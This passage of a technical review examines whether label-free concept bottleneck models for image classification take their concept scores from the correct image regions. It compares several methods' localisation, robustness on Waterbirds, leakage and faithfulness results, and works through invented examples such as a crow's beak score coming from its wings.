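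The evidence about location is weaker. The heat maps had an IoU of 58.3% with whole objects, compared with 53.3% for Grad-CAM and 55.8% for FullGrad, the best of the other saliency methods on this measure. FullGrad did better on mean average precision, which doesn't depend on a single threshold, at 88.4% against 85.3%. For this test, Benou and Riklin Raviv trained a separate model whose concepts were the ImageNet classes, in the form "An image of a {class}", so the test included no concept like "black beak".

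A user study also did not test where the concept scores came from. It showed 25 people the five photographs with the highest scores for a concept and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the photographs had something in common and whether the concept's name described it. SALF-CBM's concepts got clearly better ratings than an ordinary ResNet-50's output neurons, which an automatic method had named. The participants saw whole photographs without heat maps, so they could still give the concept "black beak" a 5 if its scores came from the wings.

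The maps let a user edit a concept in one part of an image. In the paper's example, the model misclassified a traffic light as a parking meter. Raising the scores for "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" over the traffic lights corrected the class. If the model averages each map before the final layer, the same increase over an equally large patch of sky would have had the same effect.

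### Cutting out the regions first

Some CBMs divide the photograph into regions before they score any concepts, so that a score computed from the pixels of a beak can't come from the wings. DCBM (Prasse, Knab and colleagues, 2025) builds its predictions on regions that a segmentation model or an object detector proposes. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the Label-free CBM. DCBM's accuracy on the birds was between 74.1% and 76.7%, depending on the source of the regions, which was about as good as the Label-free CBM's or slightly better. On ImageNet it was about 70%, five points lower than the Label-free CBM's.

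To prepare each photograph, Eisenberg and colleagues' model, SEG-MIL-CBM, first uses CLIP to score all the concepts on the whole photograph and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Grounding DINO draws boxes for these concepts, and a segmentation model called SAM turns each box into a mask. The method discards masks that are very small or very large and merges those that overlap heavily. It then cuts out each segment, and CLIP scores every concept on the cut-out.

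A shared backbone and a linear concept layer turn each segment *i* into a list of concept scores, z_i. The score for class *y* is a weighted sum over the segments:

ℓ_y = Σ_i a_iy · (w_y · z_i)

Here w_y contains the concept weights for the class, and a_iy is a learned attention weight. The attention weights for each class sum to 1. The formula leaves out a constant and an optional correction for segment size. Suppose a photograph has three segments, a head, a wing and some water, with attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and class scores of 4, 3 and −1. They contribute 2.0, 0.9 and −0.2, for a total of 2.7. Each contribution also splits into concepts, so the explanation can show how much "black beak" in the head segment added to the total.

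Training minimises the usual class loss plus λ times a second loss, which is lower when a segment's concept scores point in the same direction as CLIP's scores for that segment. The network scores each segment without the rest of the image, so no loss is needed to tie the scores to a region. Only the attention weights depend on the other segments.

But the segment may not match the part that the concept names. A segment for "black beak" might contain the whole bird, and CLIP can then score the concept by recognising a crow. Some results suggest that many segments are this large. When Eisenberg and colleagues kept only one randomly chosen segment, the model predicted the same species as before in 68% of the photographs. When they kept only the segment that contributed most, it did so in 90.5%.

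In a test with annotated bird parts, the model's localisation score was 56.0%, against 4.4% for random pixels. Ranking the segments by CLIP's scores, without the trained model, gave 55.9%, so training added nothing measurable to the localisation that the segmentation and CLIP already provided. The researchers also compared the model's reported concepts with the human-labelled attributes of the birds. The model's average precision in ranking the attributes was 18.4%, against 11.2% for random attributes, so the names attached to the segments are only weakly reliable.

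### Whether regions protect against misleading backgrounds

SEG-MIL-CBM has the most direct evidence on backgrounds. Eisenberg and colleagues measured its accuracy on Waterbirds for the combination of bird and scenery where accuracy was lowest. They did the same on Pawrious, a set of dog images they generated, in which 90% of the companion dogs in the training set stand on snow and 90% of the working dogs are in a jungle.

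| Model | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Pawrious, average | Pawrious, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 97.3 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 75.6 |
| Label-free CBM | 81.8 | 54.6 | 94.7 | 46.7 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 80.6 | 57.9 | 91.2 | 19.3 |
| SALF-CBM, reimplemented | 78.9 | 65.1 | – | – |
| SEG-MIL-CBM | 85.7 | 72.0 | 97.7 | 87.4 |

SEG-MIL-CBM performed best of the CBMs on the worst groups, and by a very large margin on Pawrious. Methods that aim only at robustness did much better than SEG-MIL-CBM on Waterbirds, with 86.0% and 92.9% on the worst group, but they don't explain their predictions through concepts.

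The researchers then removed parts of the model to see which ones mattered on Waterbirds. Treating the whole photograph as a single segment lowered the worst-group accuracy from 71.3% to 68.7%, a drop only slightly larger than the variation between runs. Replacing the attention weights with a plain average lowered it to 66.5%. Without the loss that ties the concept scores to CLIP's, it was 72.0%. The protection therefore doesn't depend on the concepts having the right meaning, so a good result on Waterbirds is weak evidence that the "black beak" score comes from a beak.

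The segments still include scenery. On 1,000 test photographs, keeping only the foreground segments raised worst-group accuracy from 70.5% to 78.1% and barely changed average accuracy. So the attention weights reduce the influence of the background but don't eliminate it.

With CLIP's vision transformer as the backbone, SEG-MIL-CBM reached 77.4% accuracy on the birds and 78.5% on ImageNet, two to four points below a linear classifier on CLIP's features. It also has to run CLIP, Grounding DINO and SAM on every new photograph before classifying it. The bird model needs most of its concepts. When Eisenberg and colleagues restricted it to about five active concepts, its accuracy fell almost to chance, so a short list of concepts can't explain its predictions.

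### Learning concepts from patches and naming them later

All the methods so far start with a list of names and look for the matching regions. *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) instead finds patterns that recur in small patches and names them afterwards.

Their model takes the patch tokens from the last layer of CLIP's vision transformer. Because these are noisy, it first smooths them by pooling patches that look similar to DINO, a vision model trained without labels. A sparse autoencoder then rewrites the features F_p of each patch *p* as a combination of a few concepts:

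F_p ≈ Σ_k a_pk · d_k + b

Here d_k is the direction of concept *k* in feature space, a_pk is its strength in the patch, and *b* is a constant. Only about 12 of the 8,192 concepts are active in a patch. The network learns by rebuilding the features of patches from a collection of about 12 million web images, without class or concept labels. It also has to rebuild them from only the first part of its concept list, which pushes general concepts to the front and specialised ones to the back.

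The method names each concept with the word whose CLIP text embedding is closest to d_k. For specialised concepts, it first adds the directions of their parents, which are more general concepts that are nearly always active in the same patches. "Leatherback turtle", for example, could have "turtle" as a parent.

The strengths a_pk directly form a map for each concept. Wittenmayer and colleagues tested these maps on PartImageNet and COCO-Stuff, two datasets with annotated parts and regions. For each concept, they found the annotated part that its map overlapped most. The average IoU with that part was about 44% on both datasets, clearly higher than SALF-CBM's on the same test.

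This shows that the concepts correspond to real parts of objects, but not that they have the right names. The test picks the best match among all the parts, so a concept called "beak" that responds to wings could get a high score. In a separate test of the names, the researchers asked people to describe concepts in one or two words. The answers were much closer to the assigned names than to names drawn at random, but random names are a weak baseline, and the researchers acknowledge that the naming still needs work. In another study, five raters judged the highlighted regions for each of 1,000 concepts, and more than half of the time they found the regions mostly or completely consistent.

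A linear classifier on the pooled concept strengths reached 78.9% accuracy on ImageNet and 55.4% on Places365, a dataset of scenes, compared with 80.2% and 55.1% for a linear classifier on CLIP's own features. The method therefore loses little accuracy, but users can't choose the concepts. A dermatologist who wants a score for "irregular border" can get one only if one of the 8,192 patterns happens to match it.

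CLIP's patch tokens already carry some information from elsewhere in the photograph, and the smoothing adds more by pooling similar patches. If DINO's features for a crow's beak and wings are similar, the smoothing will mix some of the wings' CLIP features into the beak's.

### Shrinking each concept's response to one spot

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Your Concepts*, propose an addition that fits most existing CBMs. They apply the concept weights to every cell before pooling, which gives a map for each concept, and find the cell with the highest value, (μ_x, μ_y). Then they multiply the map by a Gaussian mask centred on that cell:

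m(u,v) = exp( −[ (u − μ_x)² + (v − μ_y)² ] / 2σ² )

The width σ is large at first and shrinks during training:

σ = σ_end + ½ (σ_start − σ_end) · (1 + cos( π · (t − t_w) / (t_m − t_w) ))

Here *t* is the current training step, t_w is the end of a warm-up period without masks, and t_m is the total number of steps. When σ is 7 cells, a response three cells from the peak keeps 91% of its value, so the mask has little effect on a 7 by 7 grid. When σ is 1, that response keeps about 1%, and the concept score comes almost entirely from the peak and its neighbours.

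The masks prevent a concept from responding to the whole bird, but they don't ensure that it responds to the right part. If "black beak" responds most strongly to a wing when the mask starts to shrink, the mask shrinks around the wing. Wan and colleagues expect the right location to emerge because several classes share a concept. This works only if the classes that share a black beak don't also share black wings.

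The labels may make this harder. The method can use human concept labels where a dataset has them, but otherwise a language model and a multimodal model generate labels for each class. Every photograph of a crow would then get the same labels, whether or not its beak is visible.

The masks reduced accuracy only slightly on the birds, where the model reached 76.1% and an ordinary network 76.7%. The difference was larger on ImageNet, at 73.6% against 76.4%, but the model was still more accurate than the other CBMs in the comparison.

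### Methods that use human concept labels

Three other models are often compared with label-free CBMs, but they learn from human concept labels, so they aren't label-free.

Zhang and colleagues trained their model, SL-CBM, on the human attribute labels in RIVAL-10. A 1 by 1 convolution turns CLIP's image features into a map for each concept. An attention module then combines these maps with the similarities between the whole image and each concept to produce the concept scores. The training loss has terms for the class and for the human concept labels, plus an entropy term that favours having only a few concepts respond at each position in the maps.

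None of these terms uses the true location of a concept, and the masks in RIVAL-10 serve only for testing. On that dataset, SL-CBM's concept maps had an average IoU of 16.2%, slightly below the 17.1% of the strongest competing model, published by Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues in 2024. SL-CBM did better on Compact IoU (44.6% against 39.3%), so its maps were probably smaller and more precise. It also had higher concept accuracy (90.2% against 85.7%).

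Zhang and colleagues conclude that their model locates concepts better than the others, but their results only partly support this. They compared its built-in maps with Grad-CAM maps for the rival, although they consider Grad-CAM unreliable on transformers. For whole objects, every model's class maps had an average IoU below 0.2%, even though the objects are large and the models almost always recognised them. Such low values suggest a problem with the class maps or the scoring. The attention module raises a further doubt because the whole-image similarities also feed into the concept scores, so a score can depend on pixels that its map doesn't show.

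*Concepts Worth Having* starts from a small number of labelled photographs and spreads their labels to the rest. Its model, VH-CBM, represents each photograph by a single embedding from CLIP or DINOv3. For each concept, a Gaussian process predicts the label of a new photograph from the labelled ones, with most weight on those whose embeddings are close:

K(z, z′) = α² · exp( −‖z − z′‖² / 2ρ² )

Here z and z′ are two embeddings, and α and ρ are constants the method learns from the data. The Gaussian process also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The researchers started with 40 labelled photographs and added 60 at a time, up to 340, using these estimates to decide which concepts to have labelled.

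On the birds, this was 7% of the training set. VH-CBM's average F1 score for the concepts was 0.82 with CLIP and 0.89 with DINOv3. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives that the model finds. VLG-CBM scored 0.79, the Label-free CBM 0.48, and a CBM trained on all the human labels 0.86. On a set of skin lesions, VH-CBM scored about 0.67, and the three label-free models all scored 0.42.

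These large improvements in concept accuracy come with no demonstrable improvement in location, because the method uses one embedding for the whole photograph and has no maps. Two photographs of crows, one with the beak visible and one with it hidden, probably have similar embeddings and so get similar scores for "black beak". Labels that are the same for every photograph of a species even reward this. With DINOv3, the model recognised both species and concepts better, as we would expect if it inferred many of the concepts from the species.

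### What can still go wrong in each method

The localisation results can't be ranked together because the papers measured them differently. Jeon and colleagues measured overlap with bird, animal and car parts, *Show and Tell* used whole objects, Wittenmayer and colleagues matched each concept to its best-fitting part, and Zhang and colleagues weighted their scores by class accuracy. Of the methods without human labels, only the Locality-aware CBM has results for named part concepts with the part blanked out. Cutting out the segments is stricter in principle because it removes the other pixels instead of discouraging their use, but the segments must contain the part and little else.

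| Method | Human concept labels | What carries the location | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locality-aware CBM, Jeon and colleagues | None | Loss that matches each cell's share of the score to a prototype's map | CLIP's errors on crops; cells that draw on the whole photograph |
| SALF-CBM, *Show and Tell* | None | CLIP scores with a red circle at each location | CLIP's response to the species outside the circle |
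| DCBM, Prasse and colleagues | None | Regions from a detector or segmentation model | Missing or badly drawn regions |
| SEG-MIL-CBM, Eisenberg and colleagues | None | Separate scores for cut-out segments | Segments that show the whole bird; CLIP's errors on segments |
| CFM, Wittenmayer and colleagues | None | Concepts learned from single patches | Wrong names; patch features that include other patches |
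| Shrinking masks, Wan and colleagues | Where a dataset has them | Gaussian mask around each concept's peak | Peaks on the wrong part; labels that are the same for a whole class |
| Model by Selvaraj and colleagues | Some | No maps of its own | Parts that occur together |
| SL-CBM, Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Concept maps that feed into the scores | Maps without location targets; whole-image similarities that bypass the maps |
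| VH-CBM, *Concepts Worth Having* | A few hundred photographs | Nothing | Concepts inferred from the species |

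## What wrong regions do and do not take away from the explanation

No current method guarantees that the score for "black beak" comes from a beak, and in the best-known label-free CBMs it often comes from another part of the image. These models can still be useful as explanations, because a score from the wrong region harms some uses much more than others. People use concept explanations to see how a model arrived at a class, to predict what it would do with another photograph, to correct its mistakes, and to learn what a photograph shows.

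### A crow with a pale beak

In an invented example, a CBM has two concepts, "black beak" and "black wings", and two classes, crow and cattle egret. A concept scores 1 if the model classifies it as present and −1 if not. The weights for crow are 0.9 for the beak and 0.3 for the wings. The weights for egret are −0.9 and −0.3, so the model predicts "crow" whenever the crow score is positive. In the training images, every crow was black all over and every egret was white with a yellow beak. The "black beak" neuron learned to respond to the wings.

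An ordinary crow gets a 1 on both concepts, so its crow score is 1.2. The predicted class is right, and both concepts are in the photograph. A user who looks at the contributions will conclude that the model relies mainly on the beak, and will base their expectations for unusual crows on that.

| Photograph | Crow score the user expects | Crow score the model gives |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crow | 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 | 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 |
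| Crow with a pale beak | −0.9 + 0.3 = −0.6 | 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 |
| Crow with white wings | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | −0.9 − 0.3 = −1.2 |

The model classifies the crow with the pale beak correctly and the one with white wings as an egret, which is the opposite of what the user expects.

The user can also draw a false conclusion about the bird itself. For the crow with the pale beak, the explanation still lists "black beak" as the main reason for the class. Someone who searches a large collection for crows with discoloured beaks would therefore miss this one. Class accuracy does not reveal the error, because the predicted class is correct.

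In every row, the model's crow score is the exact sum of its contributions, so the calculation from concept scores to class is as transparent as in a model with perfect localisation. The mistake is to read the 0.9 as "the model saw a black beak". If the user knew that this neuron responds to wings and renamed it, the predictions in the middle column would be right.

### Correcting a score

Suppose the user notices the pale beak and changes the "black beak" score to −1. The crow score drops from 1.2 to −0.6, and the model now predicts "egret", so an accurate correction has made a correct prediction wrong. But a model with the same weights and a correctly located beak score would have predicted "egret" from the start. Once a user replaces a score, it no longer matters which pixels the original score came from, because only the inserted value reaches the final layer.

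This makes it hard to interpret an experiment that seems to link localisation to intervention. On the bird dataset CUB, Zhang and colleagues replaced up to 110 predicted concepts with their true values, in several orders, in their own SL-CBM, the post-hoc CBM and the model of Selvaraj and colleagues. SL-CBM benefited, and the other two models got worse. The researchers conclude that intervention can do harm when a model hasn't learned its concepts faithfully, and that SL-CBM's better localisation made intervention more effective.

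The experiment doesn't show that localisation was the cause. The usual CUB list has 112 concepts, so after 110 corrections almost none of a model's own scores remain. If the model still gets the species wrong, its final layer must be a poor fit for the true values. Localisation could affect this only indirectly, through the scores used to train the final layer.

The models also differed in other ways. The table gives percentages for CUB. The researchers prefer to measure localisation with Average Gain when there are no masks.

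| Model | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy | Average Gain, concept maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM | 69.4 | 58.9 | 2.5 |
| Model of Selvaraj and colleagues | 59.2 | 51.2 | 9.0 |
| SL-CBM | 83.7 | 60.9 | 10.6 |

SL-CBM learned from human concept labels and predicted the concepts much more accurately, so its final layer had learned from scores closer to the true values. The model of Selvaraj and colleagues had an Average Gain close to SL-CBM's, yet it got worse under intervention, as the post-hoc CBM did. Concept accuracy therefore fits the intervention results better than Average Gain does.

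The scale of the scores may matter too. SL-CBM's concept loss is smallest when every present concept scores exactly 1 more than every absent one, the same gap as between true labels of 0 and 1. The post-hoc CBM's scores need not have this gap. Suppose its scores for "black beak" range from 0.18 to 0.26 and the concept's weight for a class is 20. The concept then normally changes the class score by at most 1.6. Replacing a score of 0.26 with a 1 would add 14.8, enough to outweigh everything else. Koh and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting high and low percentiles of the training scores. If Zhang and colleagues inserted plain 0s and 1s, the mismatch in scale alone could explain the post-hoc CBM's decline.

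A better test would compare two models with the same labels, scale and concept accuracy, only one of them trained with losses that improve localisation. Huang and colleagues' prototype models come close to this, since the versions with and without the added losses were about equally accurate on intact photographs.

### Leakage can do the same damage

Another possible cause is that class information leaks through the scores. Suppose a model gives "black beak" a score of 0.90 for every crow and 0.95 for every raven. Both birds have black beaks, and both scores may come entirely from the beak. But the final layer can use the difference of 0.05 to tell the species apart. If a user corrects both scores to 1, the difference disappears and the model can no longer distinguish a crow from a raven.

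Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe this effect as a general limit on intervention. They measure a concept's leakage as

max( 0, [ I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y) ] / H(y) )

where ĉ is the predicted concept, c the true one and y the class. I is the mutual information, or how much one quantity reveals about the other, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the class. With equal numbers of crows and ravens, H(y) is 1 bit. The true concept reveals nothing about which of the two species it is, while the predicted score reveals it completely, so the leakage is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the maximum.

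Reducing leakage doesn't necessarily make a model use the right regions. Raman and colleagues tried a known remedy for leakage on their synthetic shapes, adding a direct path from the image to the class so that the concept scores no longer needed to carry extra information. In the deeper networks, changing pixels outside the concept region could still shift a score by nearly its full range.

### Meaningless concepts that classify well

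If a concept score can carry class information regardless of its name, the names may not be needed for accuracy. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* tested this with concept lists unrelated to the images, including one of random strings such as "yeoxs" and another of terms from a text about Roman law. CBMs with these lists were still more than 85% accurate on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

The paper traces this to the design of many label-free CBMs, in which both the concept layer and the final layer are linear. If f(x) is the list of image features, W_c the weights of the concept layer and W_f those of the final layer, the class scores are

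W_f · (W_c · f(x)) = (W_f · W_c) · f(x)

Multiplying the concept layer's weights by the final layer's weights gives another set of weights on the original features. The final layer can therefore compensate for whatever the concept layer does, as long as the concept layer preserves enough information.

Srivastava and colleagues had already proved that as many random concepts as there are features are enough. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that fewer may do, because a network's features usually don't vary independently. Suppose the features are three numbers, but the third always equals the sum of the other two, so they have the form (s, t, s + t). Two arbitrary concepts, such as

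c₁ = s + 2t and c₂ = 2s − t

then carry everything, because s = (c₁ + 2c₂)/5 and t = (2c₁ − c₂)/5. For the features (2, 1, 3), the concept scores are 4 and 3, and the two formulas give back 2 and 1. The researchers prove the general version for features that lie in a flat subspace: the number of random concepts needs only to match the dimension of the subspace. In their test on CIFAR-100, CBMs with named concepts did little better than CBMs with the same number of random ones.

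These results explain why using the wrong region can reduce accuracy so little. A random concept has no right region, and the final layer can still recover the species from a few hundred of them. But the tests don't show that the concepts in any particular CBM are meaningless. A linear layer that responded only to black beaks would also be part of one linear classifier, and its scores would still indicate black beaks.

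*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes a concept layer with a ReLU in the middle, a nonlinear step that the final layer can't easily undo. With this change, replacing the relevant concepts with irrelevant ones lowered accuracy on the ImageNet subset by roughly 25 percentage points. Accuracy therefore reflects the choice of concepts more than it did before. It still doesn't show whether the scores come from the right regions, because a relevant concept can help predict the class even when its score comes from the wrong part of the bird.

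### How well the scores fit their names

Checking whether the names fit requires comparing the scores with human labels. Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) did this for three label-free CBMs in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* They gave every model the same human-written concept list so that differences between lists couldn't affect the comparison. The table shows their results for birds and for CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs for which the model predicts the labelled gender from concepts such as "wearing necktie".

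| Model | Birds, class F1 | Birds, concept AUC | Birds, leakage | Faces, class F1 | Faces, concept AUC | Faces, leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with human labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

On the birds, the Label-free CBM recognised species about as well as the CBM trained with human labels, but its concept scores matched the human labels far less well. On the faces, all three label-free models predicted the class better than the human-labelled CBM but the concepts much worse. VLG-CBM's concept scores on the birds were the exception, presumably because its detector labels birds well. Debole and colleagues put the detector's precision on birds at 97% and its recall at 90%. Its precision on computer-generated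 3D shapes was only 18%.

The AUC values are strange because random scores should give 0.5, and a value of 0.25 would mean that a model tends to rank photographs without the concept above those with it. Several models seem unlikely to do this for most concepts. The researchers may have computed something other than the usual AUC, such as the area under a precision–recall curve, for which random scores give a much lower value. It is therefore safer to use the values to rank the models than to judge how bad each one is.

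The leakage column also needs some care. Debole and colleagues sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the class, starting with the weakest. They then train two simple classifiers on the first concept, on the first two, and so on. One classifier gets the model's scores and the other gets the true labels. The measure is

LEAK = (1 / kZ) Σ_ℓ max( F_model(ℓ) − F_true(ℓ), 0 )

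where F is the F1 score with the first ℓ of the k concepts, and Z is 1 minus the average of F_true. For example, suppose that with one, two and three concepts the true labels give 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, and the model's scores give 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. The positive differences are 0.4 and 0.2, and Z is 0.53, so LEAK is 0.6 / (3 · 0.53) ≈ 0.38.

The measure counts only what the model's scores add beyond the true labels. On the birds, the true labels are enough to identify the species, so the scores can add little. Debole and colleagues also caution that a model with low class accuracy will show less leakage. The Label-free CBM's value of 0.01 is therefore weak evidence that its bird scores carry no hidden information about the species. Without such information, it is hard to see how concepts that fit so poorly could identify the species so well.

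### A final layer that cannot compensate

Schmalwasser and colleagues found a way to expose poor concept scores. They used computer-generated images of single objects, each with a known shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square. A fixed rule determines each object's class from these true concepts. They first trained the final layer on the model's scores as usual, then replaced it with the correct rule, which can't adapt to scores that measure something other than the intended concepts.

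| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, learned final layer | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP, in a Label-free CBM | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3, in a Label-free CBM | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO, in VLG-CBM | 85% | 100% | 4% |

With a learned final layer, every model classified the images almost perfectly. When the correct rule replaced that layer, VLG-CBM's accuracy was 4%, barely better than guessing among the 36 classes. Its concept accuracy was 85%, but a model can score high on that measure by rarely marking any concept as present, since most concepts are absent from any one image. The detector had trouble finding these concepts at all, probably because it was trained on natural photographs. VLG-CBM does much better on birds, so the 4% result is a poor guide to its performance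 there.

The first row matters most for label-free CBMs in general. A quarter of the labels were wrong, yet the concept layer learned almost the right concepts, because random mistakes largely cancel out. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that errors do lasting harm when they correlate with the image features. For a concept with true value c*, label c̃ and image feature f_j, the harmful quantity is the average over the training images of

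(c̃ − c*) · f_j

Suppose f_j is 1 for orioles and 0 for other birds, and the labels mark "long tail" as visible on every oriole, including those whose tail is behind a branch. The error is then 1 on some orioles and never −1, so the average can't be zero. More photographs won't help, because their labels will have the same mistake. Errors from context are nearly always of this kind, since a labeller that relies on the species or the scenery makes the same mistake whenever that species or scenery appears.

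Neither study measures which pixels a score depends on. Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept layer faithful if it predicts the true concept values as well as possible, so a beak score computed from the wings would count as faithful if wings reliably predicted beaks. Debole and colleagues also report the Oracle Impurity Score, which compares how well the predicted and the true concepts predict one another. But Raman and colleagues found that this measure didn't distinguish models whose scores depended heavily on irrelevant pixels from models whose scores depended on them less.

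### What people can tell by reading an explanation

Could an attentive user notice that concept scores come from the wrong regions? Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the interpretability of their Label-free CBM with diagrams of its largest weights. On ImageNet, "citrus fruit" counts strongly towards both orange and lemon, orange colours count towards orange, and yellow colours and limes count towards lemon. Their scene model uses ice and snow to distinguish a snowy mountain from an ordinary one, for which it uses concepts such as "lava" and "crater". They judge that these rules largely agree with intuition.

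A check like this can reveal an absurd rule, such as a positive weight between "lava" and a snowy mountain, but not a wrong region, because it compares a concept's name with a class's name and involves no photograph. If the score for "citrus fruit" came from the bowl or the table, the diagram would look the same. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* offers similar evidence in its judgment that its models' top concepts match their classes well. The user study in *Show and Tell* couldn't reveal a wrong region either.

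The explanation of a single photograph has much the same problem. When Raman and colleagues ran their masking test on a Label-free CBM, covering the part that a concept names changed the concept's score by 0.053 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.052. A user who sees a bar for "black beak" next to a photograph of a black beak has no reason to suspect that the score may depend no more on the beak than on an unrelated part.

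A useful user study would ask people to predict how a concept score changes when the image changes. Participants could see a photograph with its concept scores and class, then a second photograph in which only the beak has a different colour. If they expect the "black beak" score to fall and it doesn't, the explanation has misled them. Asking them whether an explanation seems reasonable would miss this, because misleading explanations often seem the most reasonable.

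### When the surroundings are good evidence

There are good reasons to let a concept score depend on context. A birdwatcher who sees an orchard oriole with its tail behind a branch still believes it has a long tail. If nearly all orchard orioles have one, "present" is the best answer for this bird too. A model that used only the tail's pixels would have no evidence either way.

The name "long tail" can describe either the bird or what the photograph shows. After the majority vote within each species, the labels in CUB describe the bird, so a model that infers a hidden tail from the species gives an answer that matches these labels. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that when the tail is hidden, a model has to rely on something like the colour of the chest.

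Their definition of the concept region, as the smallest set of pixels that determines whether the concept is present, can select the wrong part of the image when features are correlated. If the tail is out of view and the chest colour always matches the tail colour, the region might be on the chest. And if every black-winged bird in a dataset has a black beak, the wings determine the concept "black beak" even when the beak is in view. The definition gives the intended region only if "determines" applies to every bird that could exist, not just those in the dataset.

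Some concepts have no sharp region. The human-written list for CUB that Debole and colleagues used includes three sizes, two body shapes ("duck-like" and "perching-like") and six primary colours, all of which describe the whole bird. It also includes beak length relative to head length, which requires looking at both parts. These make up only about a tenth of the 112 concepts. Most of the others name a definite part, such as the nape, throat or crown.

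Even without saliency maps, tests that cover or replace parts of the photograph show that concept scores depend only weakly on the named part. Defenders of label-free CBMs can also point out that saliency maps are unreliable, which is a good reason to doubt individual maps but doesn't affect these tests.

Raman and colleagues reply that basing a score on correlations means concepts and classes are no longer separate. The model is supposed to conclude that a bird is a crow because its beak is black. If it inferred the black beak because the bird looks like a crow, the explanation is circular.

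The circularity also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose an explanation lists five features, each of which would triple the odds of a crow if observed independently. Together they would multiply the odds by 3⁵ = 243. But if all five scores come from the same patch of black feathers, they amount to one observation, which only triples the odds. The final layer can allow for this overlap because it learned its weights from the overlapping scores, but a user who counts five long bars as separate evidence will overestimate the support for a crow.

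I think both arguments are partly right, and they conflict less than they seem to. Context is a fair substitute for a part the photograph doesn't show, but a poor one when the part is plainly visible and contradicts the context. The table compares three ways of scoring "long tail" on an oriole, assuming that 98% of orioles have one.

| Photograph | Tail only | Tail if visible, otherwise species | Species only |
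|---|---|---|---|
| Long tail in view | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Tail behind a branch | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Tail feathers visibly missing | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |

The middle column describes a sensible birdwatcher. The last column describes a model that never looks at the tail.

Blanking out a part in a deletion test is much like hiding it behind a branch, so a high score afterwards is compatible with both of the last two columns. Label-free CBMs kept 79% to 90% of the score on bird photographs, but this doesn't by itself prove that they ignored the parts. Replacing the part with a different one, such as a short tail or a pale beak, would show which column applies. The maps and the comparisons with hidden parts make the species-only reading more likely for many concepts, but they can't prove it.

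### What a user can still rely on

Even if every beak score comes from a wing, a user can still learn from the arithmetic that turns concept scores into a class. They can check which scores decided a class and by how much, find out whether a wrong prediction rests on one score or many, and compare the weights of two classes.

The scores can still partly serve to describe a bird. If a "black beak" score means that the bird probably has a black beak, the model can acceptably infer it from the species, provided that someone has checked the scores against labels for the same kind of photographs. By Debole and colleagues' measure, VLG-CBM's bird concepts come fairly close to this standard and the Label-free CBM's don't. But a score inferred from the species adds little to a field guide's description of the predicted species.

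A concept score based on context doesn't help a user who wants to find unusual birds, predict the effect of a change, or discover that a model relies on the wrong thing. These tasks all depend on cases where the part doesn't match its surroundings. A CBM should be especially good at exposing a shortcut, such as judging "red fruit" by the fruit bowl, but its explanation hides the shortcut when the score comes from the wrong region.

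Whether a correction works depends more on the final layer than on the region. Corrections work best when the final layer was trained on true concept values, which is called independent training. Moreau and colleagues note that this reduces leakage but lowers class accuracy. It also requires concept labels, which a label-free CBM doesn't have, so its users have to try each correction and see whether the prediction improves, as Oikarinen and colleagues did when they removed the hat from the strainer.
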